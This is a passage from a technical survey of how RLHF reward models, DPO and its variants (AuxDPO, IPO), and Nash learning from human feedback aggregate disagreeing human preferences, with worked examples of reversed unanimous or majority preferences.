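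Suppose each response has two features. Two judges have the weight vector (1, 1), and a third has (−1, 0). Three responses, P, Q and R, have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first two judges rank them P, Q, R, and the third ranks them R, Q, P, so the judges split two to one on every pair.

With splits this even, the Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three rewards equally, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. P is one unit to the right of Q, and Q is one unit to the right of R and one unit above it. Each step from R to Q to P adds 0.47, so the upward unit adds nothing and θ is (0.47, 0).

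We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of R, called R′, lies slightly to the left of R and above it by a larger distance. All three judges prefer R′ to R. The first two like the upward move more than they dislike the leftward one, and the third cares only about moving left. But the fitted reward falls as a response moves left and barely changes as it moves up. The table gives the Bradley-Terry fit when the copies lie 0.02 to the left of the originals.

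| Response | Features | Value to the (1, 1) judges | Value to the (−1, 0) judge | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| P′ | (1.98, 1) | 2.98 | −1.98 | 0.93 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Q′ | (0.98, 1) | 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.48 |
| R′ | (−0.02, 0.04) | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.007 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying all three responses repeats each original comparison four times, which keeps the best θ close to its old value. The example also breaks pairwise majority consistency, because the two (1, 1) judges form a majority and a linear reward can produce their ranking. (Ge and colleagues' printed coordinates move R′ further left than up, which the (1, 1) judges would reject. The larger upward move used here corrects the slip for the Bradley-Terry loss.)

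The failure requires more responses than the linear model can score independently with its features. With two features, the model can assign any reward differences to three responses that don't lie on one line, so it is effectively unrestricted. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a fourth response is enough to produce the failure.

### Why the fit sacrifices short comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in a smaller example with a single judge, where θ must have length one. For instance, if the judge's vector is (0.5, 1) and the responses are X at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.1, 0.1), the judge ranks them X, Z, Y.

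X is about one unit from each of the others, while Z and Y are only 0.14 apart. A θ that points almost straight to the right gives large margins on both comparisons with X. It ranks Z and Y in the wrong order, but they are so close that this error adds little to the loss. The θ with the lowest total loss, 1.34, is about 3 degrees from horizontal. The judge's own direction, scaled to length one, ranks all three correctly but has a loss of 1.68, because its margins on the two comparisons with X are smaller.

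Without the limit on length, θ could point in the judge's direction and grow until the loss approached zero. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a finite budget, and long or frequent comparisons have the most influence over how training allocates it.

With several judges, disagreement can limit the length of θ without an explicit constraint. A disputed comparison with margin m contributes both ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and ln(1 + eᵐ) to the loss, so a large margin in either direction increases the loss. If the disputed comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, they keep θ short. Disagreement about some pairs can therefore cause an error on a pair that all the judges rank the same way.

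### Larger reward models

Replacing linear rewards with polynomials of the features, of any fixed degree k, does not guarantee unanimity or pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy show that both can still fail when the judges are linear, even with only two features and three judges.

At degree one, their proof gives a more alarming example than the displaced copy. Suppose the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, and that two judges care only about helpfulness and one only about harmlessness. One response is at (0, 0), and a copy at (δ, δ) is slightly better on both features. The other two responses, at about (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75), are more helpful and considerably more harmful.

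As δ shrinks, the fitted θ approaches (−1, −1), so the reward falls with both helpfulness and harmlessness. This reward still follows the two-to-one majority on the disputed pairs, and it is the only linear reward that gives exactly the margins that minimise the loss. Rewarding helpfulness alone would also rank the three main responses correctly, but the gap between the second and third would be about a quarter of the gap between the first and second, whereas the best fit needs about two-thirds. Because both fitted weights have the wrong sign, the model would misjudge every new pair in which one response is better on both features, however large the difference.

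For higher degrees, the proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses and puts k + 1 of them on each of k parallel lines. Matching the ideal rewards of the responses on these lines fixes every term of a polynomial of degree k or less except the constant, and the resulting polynomial ranks the displaced pair in the wrong order.

A similar argument applies to small neural networks. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and its width limits the number of pieces. Hollender and Kraiczy put enough responses on each piece to determine the function near the critical pair. For every width of at least two, they find a finite bound on the parameters and a set of responses for which the best network reverses a unanimous preference. The number of responses they need grows roughly as the cube of the width.

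These theorems show that, for any fixed model size, some dataset makes the fitted model reverse a unanimous preference. But for a fixed set of responses with complete comparisons, a sufficiently large network could give every response its own reward, which would restore the unrestricted fit and so preserve unanimous preferences.

### What extra capacity cannot fix

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is the gap between the model's loss and the loss of a predictor that gives every p(y ≻ y′) exactly. *Embedding loss* arises when the features give different responses the same vector, which forces their rewards to be equal. The rest is *agreement cost*, which arises when no reward function can reproduce the preferences that can still be distinguished using the features.

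The paper illustrates this with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 2/3. If the features merge two of the responses, the visible preferences average out to 50–50. A constant reward fits them perfectly, so all the error is embedding loss. If the features separate all three responses, there is no embedding loss and the full cycle is visible. The best reward is still constant, but all the error is now agreement cost. In both cases, the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison between different responses.

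So richer features changed the kind of error in this example but not its size. The paper makes the stronger claim that total error can be lowest at an intermediate level of detail. It reports such minima in experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences, including joke ratings and sushi rankings.

This intermediate minimum seems unlikely to be a property of the ideal solution. If richer features preserve all the old distinctions and the model can assign any reward to each distinguishable response, it can still give equal rewards to responses that the old features did not distinguish. That reproduces its earlier rewards, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Under these conditions, the minimum must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or an extra restriction on the rewards.

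The paper's lower bound includes a restriction of this kind, since it covers only rewards whose predicted split for each pair is no more lopsided than the visible split. The paper calls this restriction mild, but ordinary RLHF violates it in Population 1, where 60% of judges prefer A to C and the fitted model predicts 78%.

The decomposition is exact. It shows that a larger reward model with better features can remove the errors caused by failing to distinguish between different responses, but cannot make cyclic preferences fit a single scale.

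### Changing the aggregation rule

For unrestricted rewards, taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting restores pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues show that this also works for linear rewards whenever some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. But they prove that no linear rule based only on majority votes can guarantee unanimity.

Their proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them are one unit from the origin, in the positive and negative directions of each feature. The ninth, M, is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), and majorities prefer it to all the others. No linear reward can put M first, because M's reward is at most 0.8 times the largest absolute weight in θ, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that weight. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues construct a population of five judges who all prefer M to that response. The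 majority preferences are the same in all eight populations, so a method that uses only the majority winner of each comparison cannot distinguish them. Any ranking it returns places at least one response above M, which violates unanimity in the population whose judges all prefer M to that response.

Ge and colleagues' own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, treats unanimous preferences as a separate constraint. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward can put there without reversing any unanimous preference. This is always possible because each judge's own ranking respects every unanimous preference.

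The rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. A winning response also never loses its place because a judge moves it up.

To provide these guarantees, the rule replaces ordinary gradient training with a series of small linear programs, up to about 500,000 for 1,000 responses. It also requires the majority's choice for every pair and whether that choice was unanimous, which developers would have to estimate from sparse data. A single dissenting judge or mislabelled comparison removes a unanimity constraint. The guarantees cover only the responses in the dataset, and many values of θ that rank those responses identically differ on new ones.

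The rule can also change its ranking when two groups that agree are pooled. Ge and colleagues give an example in which groups of five and three judges separately produce the same ranking of seven responses, but pooling all eight judges reverses the top two responses. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which minimises the number of disagreements with the judges, avoids this and satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it fails unanimity. Adding unanimity as a constraint brings the pooling problem back.

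### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard loss and change the data. They consider an idealised dataset in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. For linear rewards, they prove that unanimity then holds for a broad class of losses that includes Bradley-Terry, provided at least two judges have different directions. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs that never appear in training.

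The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data and a fixed length for θ, each judge's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between θ and that judge's vector, and decreases as that angle shrinks. Suppose every judge approves of moving in some direction x, but the reward does not increase in that direction. Rotating θ towards x by a suitable amount brings it closer to every judge's vector. This lowers the total loss, so the original θ was not optimal.

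Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a counterexample with uniform directions in which vertical comparisons are slightly longer than horizontal ones and the two judges almost exactly oppose each other. The length condition is easier to meet, because developers can rescale each difference vector to length one before computing the loss. Rescaling doesn't change the linear judges' answers, but with real judges it would amplify the noisy answers they give about near-identical responses.

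Making the comparisons uniform in direction is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to find underrepresented directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem assumes a continuous, perfectly uniform distribution, and they leave open how many real comparisons would be needed to approximate it closely enough. A language model's feature space has thousands of dimensions, and some directions in it may not correspond to any pair of plausible responses.

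Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. Suppose just over half the judges have the vector (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). The fitted θ stays close to the diagonal, since a small change in the shares moves it only slightly. Over the whole feature space, pairwise majority consistency would require θ to point exactly along (1, 0), ignoring the minority completely, and to swing through 90 degrees if a few judges changed sides. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether anyone should want this, and a compromise does seem more sensible for two principles of nearly equal weight. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* credits them with restoring both criteria by reweighting, perhaps on the basis of an earlier version, but they prove that this one can fail.)

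### Large trained reward models

None of these theorems covers the reward models that developers train. Developers often adjust the features along with the final layer, and Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that their impossibility results extend to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

We also can't tell from the results how often reversals happen. Each proof relies on responses at precise positions, which depend on the loss and the size of the model, and assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Some reversals would hardly matter in practice. For example, R and R′ are nearly the same response, and their rewards differ by 0.007. The helpfulness example is more worrying, because the error extends to large differences that the training data didn't cover.

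An ordinary accuracy score could easily miss such errors, since the reward model ranks most pairs resembling its training data correctly. Developers who collect a separate judgement for each principle could set aside pairs on which all the judgements agree, especially those whose feature differences are short or point in unusual directions, and count how often the reward model scores the worse response higher.

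## DPO with a limited policy class: how the learned order can flip

Limited capacity is also a problem for DPO, which uses the policy itself in place of a separate reward model and so cannot learn a reward that the policy cannot represent. As a result, DPO can make the best response the least likely one, even when all the judges share the same reward and the data are unlimited.

### Deriving the loss

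For a given reward r, the second stage of RLHF chooses the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over responses y from π, and π_ref is the reference policy. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting for r shows that the objective equals τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

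The same formula also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and puts the reward differences into the Bradley-Terry loss:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(τ log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − τ log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]).

The quantity τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's *implied reward*. Minimising L is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded comparisons, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training.

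Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), claim that this simplification involves no loss of generality. Their claim assumes that judges' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class is rich enough to contain π*. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the second assumption formally and point out that even deriving the loss requires it.

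If the policy can be any distribution, every reward has a matching policy, so DPO minimises the same loss as RLHF with an unrestricted reward model. The two methods then have the same solution whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. The Bradley-Terry assumption ensures that this solution is the right one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that without this assumption, DPO ranks responses by their Borda scores. It therefore picks B in Population 1, just as RLHF does.

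### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, keep the Bradley-Terry assumption and drop the other one. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Therefore, 73% of judges prefer response 2 to response 1, 88% prefer 2 to 3, and 73% prefer 1 to 3, which makes response 2 the Condorcet winner.

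The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and the probability of response 3 is always between theirs.

The dataset contains 5 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, 5 of responses 2 and 3, and 50 of responses 3 and 1. DPO settles at θ ≈ 0.40. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it settles at about −0.43.

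| | True reward | Reference | DPO, counts 5/5/50 | DPO, counts 10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Response 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 1 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

With the uneven counts, the best response becomes the least likely and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. The figures assume that the judges' answers split exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so sampling error cannot be the cause.

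This derivation of θ = 0.40 uses τ = 1, which reproduces the published figures. Each pair's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is the product of its count, the true share minus the predicted share, and the rate at which its implied reward gap changes with θ.

| Comparison | Count | True share preferring the first | Implied reward gap | Pull at θ = 0 | Pull at θ = 0.40 |
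|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 | 0.73 prefer 2, so 0.27 | 2θ | −2.3 | −4.2 |
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 0.88 | −θ | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 1 or 3 | 50 | 0.73 | θ | +11.6 | +6.6 |

The 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 correctly favour response 1. But this policy can only put response 1 above response 3 by raising θ, which pushes response 2 down. The other two pairs favour a lower θ, and the opposing effects balance at θ ≈ 0.40. When those two pairs have equal counts, the order flips once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as those of each other pair.

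Weakening the reference penalty τ makes the outcome worse. The loss depends only on the product τθ, so the learned θ is 0.40/τ. As τ shrinks to zero, θ grows without limit and DPO puts all its probability on response 1, although 73% of judges prefer response 2. DPO therefore fails Condorcet consistency here, even though the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy could put nearly all its probability on the winner.

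Counts like these would arise if the model that wrote the candidates produced response 2 a tenth as often as each of the others. If developers drew the pairs from the uniform reference policy, the counts would be equal and the best response would lead. So this reversal can happen only when the pairs come from another source, as they often do when developers train on a public dataset.

### The nearest reward the policy can express

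Gopalan and colleagues interpret the failure geometrically. A list of rewards for m prompt-response pairs is a point in m-dimensional space. A policy with d parameters can only produce implied rewards on a surface of at most d dimensions, and for language models d is far smaller than m. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface by picking the point whose predicted splits are closest to the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

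If the true reward lies on the surface, the weights don't matter, because every divergence can be zero. Otherwise, changing the weights changes the nearest point. In the example, the surface is a line on which response 3's reward is always halfway between the other two. Response 3 actually has the lowest reward, so the true reward is off the line, and DPO moves to opposite sides of the starting point under the two sets of counts.

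RLHF avoids this because its reward model can fit (1, 2, 0) exactly, whatever the counts. Its second stage weights responses by how often the policy produces them. Raising θ from zero moves probability from response 2 to response 1, which lowers the expected reward, so RLHF lowers θ instead. At τ = 1, θ reaches about −1.0 and response 2 has a probability of 0.66.

The comparison favours RLHF because it assumes an unrestricted reward model. A limited reward model can reverse even unanimous preferences. If it has the same architecture as the policy, it isn't obvious which method would do better. RLHF's advantage comes from being able to represent the reward separately from the policy.

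### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose to give DPO some of this separation. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to the implied reward of each response in the training data. With no restriction on the offsets, they could explain all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if we added them to the reward. Near the reference policy, this condition is

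Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters.

In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset. Their comparison therefore depends only on θ. The true gap is −1 and the implied gap is 2θ, so θ = −0.5. Giving both responses an offset of 1.5 relative to response 3 makes the other two pairs fit exactly too, so the counts no longer matter. The resulting probabilities are 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30, and the average reward is 1.20.

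Gopalan and colleagues say that AuxDPO keeps the correct ordering, but only first place is correct. The worst response is still more likely than the second best, which is unavoidable in this policy class whenever response 2 is the most likely. At τ = 1, AuxDPO also moves θ only half as far as exact RLHF does. Its guarantee uses an approximation that becomes accurate when τ is large and the policy stays close to the reference.

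For language models, AuxDPO stores two offsets per comparison. Evaluating the condition over the whole dataset takes too much computation for a large model, so the method enforces it approximately within each batch. A small extra term keeps the offsets from vanishing. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

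The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, then measured how often each model scored the better response in the RewardBench 2 benchmark above the worse one. Relative to the untrained models, DPO changed accuracy by +14%, +14% and −8% respectively, and AuxDPO by +32%, +43% and +18%. The 8B model also answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It got 25% right before preference training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. With training on MMLU-Pro questions themselves, it got 47% right after DPO and 52% after AuxDPO.

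AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when training changed only the last block of the network or a small adapter. That fits the theory, since these policies are the most restricted. But the experiments compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, not with two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that it reaches the RLHF solution in a language model. The extra offsets could help for other reasons, such as by absorbing noisy comparisons.

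### IPO and the limits of a different loss

Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO) in 2023 to fix two other problems with DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises both. First, the reward that DPO implicitly maximises may lead to a poor policy when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Second, the reference penalty can fail to keep the policy close to the reference. If every recorded comparison of a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely relative to the other, so the ratio of their probabilities grows without limit for any positive τ.

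IPO replaces the reward with a response's average probability of beating a response from a fixed policy μ. Its optimum has the same form as before, with that probability in place of r(y), and it leads to a squared loss:

Σ (log[π(y⁺)π_ref(y⁻) / (π(y⁻)π_ref(y⁺))] − 1/(2τ))².

Under IPO, a unanimous pair has a finite target, a log ratio of 1/(2τ). If a share p of judges prefers the first response, opposing judgements offset each other, and the best log ratio for that pair alone is (2p − 1)/(2τ). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in Azar and colleagues' small synthetic experiment, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

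With an unrestricted policy and pairs drawn independently from μ, IPO reaches its intended optimum without any Bradley-Terry assumption. That optimum still ranks responses by Borda score relative to the reference, so IPO doesn't restore the majority's choice in Population 1.

IPO does not fix the three-response reversal either. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how IPO's derivation, like DPO's, takes the formula for the ideal policy and substitutes the policy being trained. This step is invalid when the policy class is limited. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, IPO settles at θ ≈ 0.10 and again makes response 2 the least likely. With equal counts, it settles at −0.10.

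The error comes from IPO's squared loss, not from its objective. The uneven counts correspond to a μ that produces response 2 a tenth as often as the others. For that μ, with the same one-parameter policy and τ = 1, maximising IPO's penalised objective directly gives θ of about −0.11, and response 2 leads. Minimising the squared loss moves θ about as far in the wrong direction.

### Ranking accuracy

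Earlier work had already raised the concern that DPO fails to learn the judges' order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on samples of 1,000 comparisons from common preference datasets. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%.

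They compared these scores with an ideal. If α is the share of judges who prefer the chosen response, perfect optimisation under the two DPO assumptions gives

π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻) = [π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/τ).

So even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. With τ = 0.1 and a 60% majority, training corrects the order only if the reference makes the rejected response less than about 58 times as likely as the chosen one.

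On the AlpacaFarm validation set, the four preference-trained models scored 40–42%, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. Over a range of penalty strengths, the median ideal scores were mostly above 90%, and the gaps ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal scores may be too high because, when a few judges happen to agree, the estimate of α is 1 and the formula gives an infinite ratio. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single judge's answer as the unanimous view of a population.

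They also found that DPO rarely reverses the order it starts with. The loss on a pair can fall substantially without a reversal. Suppose that τ = 0.1 and the reference makes the rejected response e²⁰ times as likely as the chosen one, which can easily happen with long texts. If training raises the chosen response's relative probability by a factor of e¹⁵, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.20, but the rejected response is still e⁵ times as likely as the chosen one.

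Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how to read this result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that the natural measure for DPO is *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often training made the preferred response more likely, relative to the other one, than it was under the reference. They show that if L exceeds the best possible loss by ε, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of its maximum, so a small excess loss guarantees near-optimal accuracy. The guarantee is loose, since an excess of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

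By this measure, a model can learn a great deal from DPO while scoring poorly on ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues had considered a similar measure but preferred ranking accuracy, because users see responses drawn from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. Low ranking accuracy seems to be weak evidence that DPO failed to fit the data, but a better fit does not guarantee that the model will answer well. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rates rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference.

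In the three-response example, either measure can mislead badly. On comparisons with the uneven counts, DPO's reversed policy agrees with 64% of the judges' answers, compared with 36% for any policy that puts response 2 first. Because 50 of the 60 comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, the reversed policy would also score higher on a test set from the same source. The MMLU-Pro exam results are therefore better evidence for AuxDPO than its accuracy on preference pairs.

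### Disagreeing judges

A larger policy would remove the reversal, but not every error. Wills and colleagues split DPO's excess loss into a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that depends on the *triangle-curl*. The triangle-curl is the squared sum of the log odds around a loop of three responses, averaged over such loops. The sum is zero in the three-response example, so all the error there comes from the limited policy. It is not zero in Population 2, so some error would remain there however large the model was.

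Even with a zero sum and an unrestricted policy, DPO can learn the wrong order if the target is the judges' average reward. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user who rate summaries by length, and each type's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
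| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others with a probability of 50.3%. Types 1 and 3 mildly prefer it to the short summary, and types 2 and 3 mildly prefer it to the long one. In each comparison, the remaining type strongly prefers the other summary, but a probability can't exceed 1, so it can't fully reflect the strength of that preference. The judges are evenly split between the short and long summaries. A single reward function fits all three splits exactly, and it puts the medium summary about 0.01 above the others, although its average reward is 0.33 below theirs.

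Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average-reward ranking from anonymous comparisons. They then show that a direct method can use a consistent loss if it has much richer data, in which one user of every type judges each pair. This loss keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree and applies the DPO loss to them, with the implied reward gap multiplied by the number of types.

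For a type with reward gap Δ, the odds of preferring the first response are e^Δ. The odds that all the types prefer the first response, rather than all preferring the second, are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the gaps. The unanimous answers therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward gap is the average gap times the number of types.

For the medium and short summaries, the gaps are 1, −3 and 1, which sum to −1. All three types agree on the medium summary 2.5% of the time and on the short one 6.9% of the time. The medium summary is therefore chosen in 27% of the unanimous answers, which corresponds to log odds of −1. Dividing by the three types gives the correct average gap of −0.33.

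The loss recovers the right answer but discards the other 90.6% of the data. The discarded share grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types are each indifferent between two responses, they all agree by chance in only 1 in 512 comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types, any consistent loss must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the reference. Intuitively, the policy stores one number for each pair, the average gap, while the chance that the types disagree depends on each type's own gap. A loss that used those disagreements would let the individual gaps affect the estimate of the average.

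They tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on chatbot conversations with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The learned order agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels. However, they built the training set by repeatedly sampling the three types' answers until they agreed, so every pair produced a usable label. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of consistency without the loss of data from discarding pairs on which the types disagree.

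Developers can work around the conflict in two ways. If they know only which labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much the judges' reward gaps vary and add a correction to DPO. This brings DPO closer to the average reward but does not make it exactly consistent. Alternatively, they can train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons and then run any direct method. This approach uses all the data and is consistent if each type's reward is learnable, but it requires a reward model for every type, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

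### The wrong link function

DPO also assumes that the *link function*, the rule that turns a reward gap into a probability, is the logistic function σ. Judges could share one reward and still follow a different rule, for example by answering almost at random when the reward gap is too small to notice.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the link be any unknown increasing function. If the policy class contains the optimal policy, the judges' answers still depend on the two responses only through one number, so the policy can be fitted without knowing the link. For the usual penalty, this number is the difference between the responses' log ratios to the reference. Kallus develops three methods. The first finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy, and the second estimates the link by regression as the policy changes. The third avoids the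 link by comparing pairs with other pairs, looking for a policy that gives larger differences to the comparisons the first response won than to those it lost.

If the link function is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be recovered, because doubling every reward gap and stretching the link to match gives the same answers. Kallus therefore fixes how far the policy may move from the reference, rather than τ, and proves that the methods converge to the best policy within that limit.

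In a simulation with 10 possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well when the link function was logistic. DPO got worse as the link function became less like the logistic, while the regression method did best throughout.

This error is milder than the reversals above. When the policy is unrestricted, all responses face the same mix of opponents, and the link is strictly increasing, a higher reward still means a higher average win rate. DPO then learns the right order but the wrong gaps between rewards. Under the most distorted link in the simulation, a reward gap of 1.5 produces a 75% preference and a gap of 3 produces 99.9%. If each preference were taken separately, DPO would fit gaps of 1.1 and 6.7. With a positive reference penalty, these errors change how the policy divides probability among the responses.

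A flexible link doesn't fix the other failures. Kallus's guarantees assume that the policy class contains the optimum and that all the answers come from one reward. The three-response example violates the first assumption, and Population 1 violates the second. No single reward fits Population 1 under any strictly increasing link, for the same reason as under Bradley-Terry.

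## Nash learning from human feedback: when the equilibrium picks the majority's choice

RLHF and DPO reduce the judges' answers to one number per response, and no set of numbers reproduces the splits in Population 1 or Population 2. NLHF, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead trains a *preference model*, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first. It then looks for a policy whose responses judges prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such policy is the one that always gives it.

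### A game between two policies

IPO already scores a response by its chance of beating a response from another policy, μ. But μ never changes, so the trained policy may still lose to a stronger opponent, as Cai and colleagues point out. NLHF lets the opponent adapt. Two players choose policies π and π′, a judge compares a response from each, and each player wants the judge to pick theirs. The first player solves

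max_π min_π′ p(π ≻ π′),

which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case win rate.

One player's gain is the other's loss, so the minimax theorem guarantees that a solution exists. The highest win rate a policy can guarantee against every opponent is one half. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can copy it, and a policy wins half its contests against a copy of itself. Both players have the same options, so each can guarantee one half.

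An *equilibrium* policy π* is therefore one with p(π* ≻ y) ≥ ½ for every response y. Checking single responses is enough, since the win rate against a mixture is an average of the win rates against its members. The results here assume perfect optimisation without a reference penalty, though real training adds one and may not converge fully.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is the *maximal lottery* from social choice theory, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn developed in 1984. The usual definition uses the number of voters who prefer one candidate to another minus the number who prefer the reverse. This difference is just p rescaled and shifted, so the solutions are the same.

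The same distribution also appears in work on duelling bandits, where an algorithm learns which option is best from pairwise comparisons alone. Researchers in that field call it the *von Neumann winner* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026, *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*). For a short list of responses with known preferences, a linear program finds this distribution quickly.

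Maura-Rivero and colleagues count a judge who is indifferent between two responses as half a vote for each. If indifferent judges pick at random, the recorded choices already have this effect. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, developers have to randomise the order.

### The Condorcet winner and the Smith set

Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and a policy π gives A with probability less than 1. If the opponent always answers A, π wins half the time when it also answers A and less than half the time when it answers anything else. Its overall win rate is below one half, so π is not an equilibrium. Always answering A guarantees a win rate of at least one half, because A beats every other response. Always answering A is therefore the only equilibrium, so NLHF is Condorcet consistent.

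Liu and colleagues also prove the converse. When there are no ties, a policy that always gives the same response is an equilibrium only if that response is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise some other response beats it, and the opponent can always give that one. So without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium must mix responses. It needs at least three, because in a mixture of two, one beats the other, and an opponent that always gave the stronger one would win.

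The proof of Condorcet consistency also works for a limited policy class if the class includes the policy that always gives the winner. In the three-response example where DPO made the best response the least likely, the one-parameter policy can put nearly all its probability on response 2, which beats both others. NLHF would push the policy towards that response whatever the counts were, since they would affect only how accurately the preference model learned each split. A preference model of limited capacity could still get a majority wrong, and NLHF would then push the policy towards the wrong response.

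To prove Smith consistency, suppose an equilibrium π gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set. Let the opponent use only the Smith-set responses in π, in the same proportions. When π's response is in the set, it has the same distribution as the opponent's, so π wins exactly half the time. When π's response is outside the set, π wins less than half the time, because every member of the Smith set beats every response outside it. So π loses on average, which an equilibrium cannot do. If π gives no probability to the Smith set, an opponent that always gives one member of the set beats π.

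Responses outside the Smith set also have no influence on the equilibrium. A policy that chooses only from the set and wins at least half the time against each member also beats every response outside it. In Population 1, RLHF selects B only because B beats C by a wide margin. NLHF still selects A if developers remove C or add more responses that lose to A.

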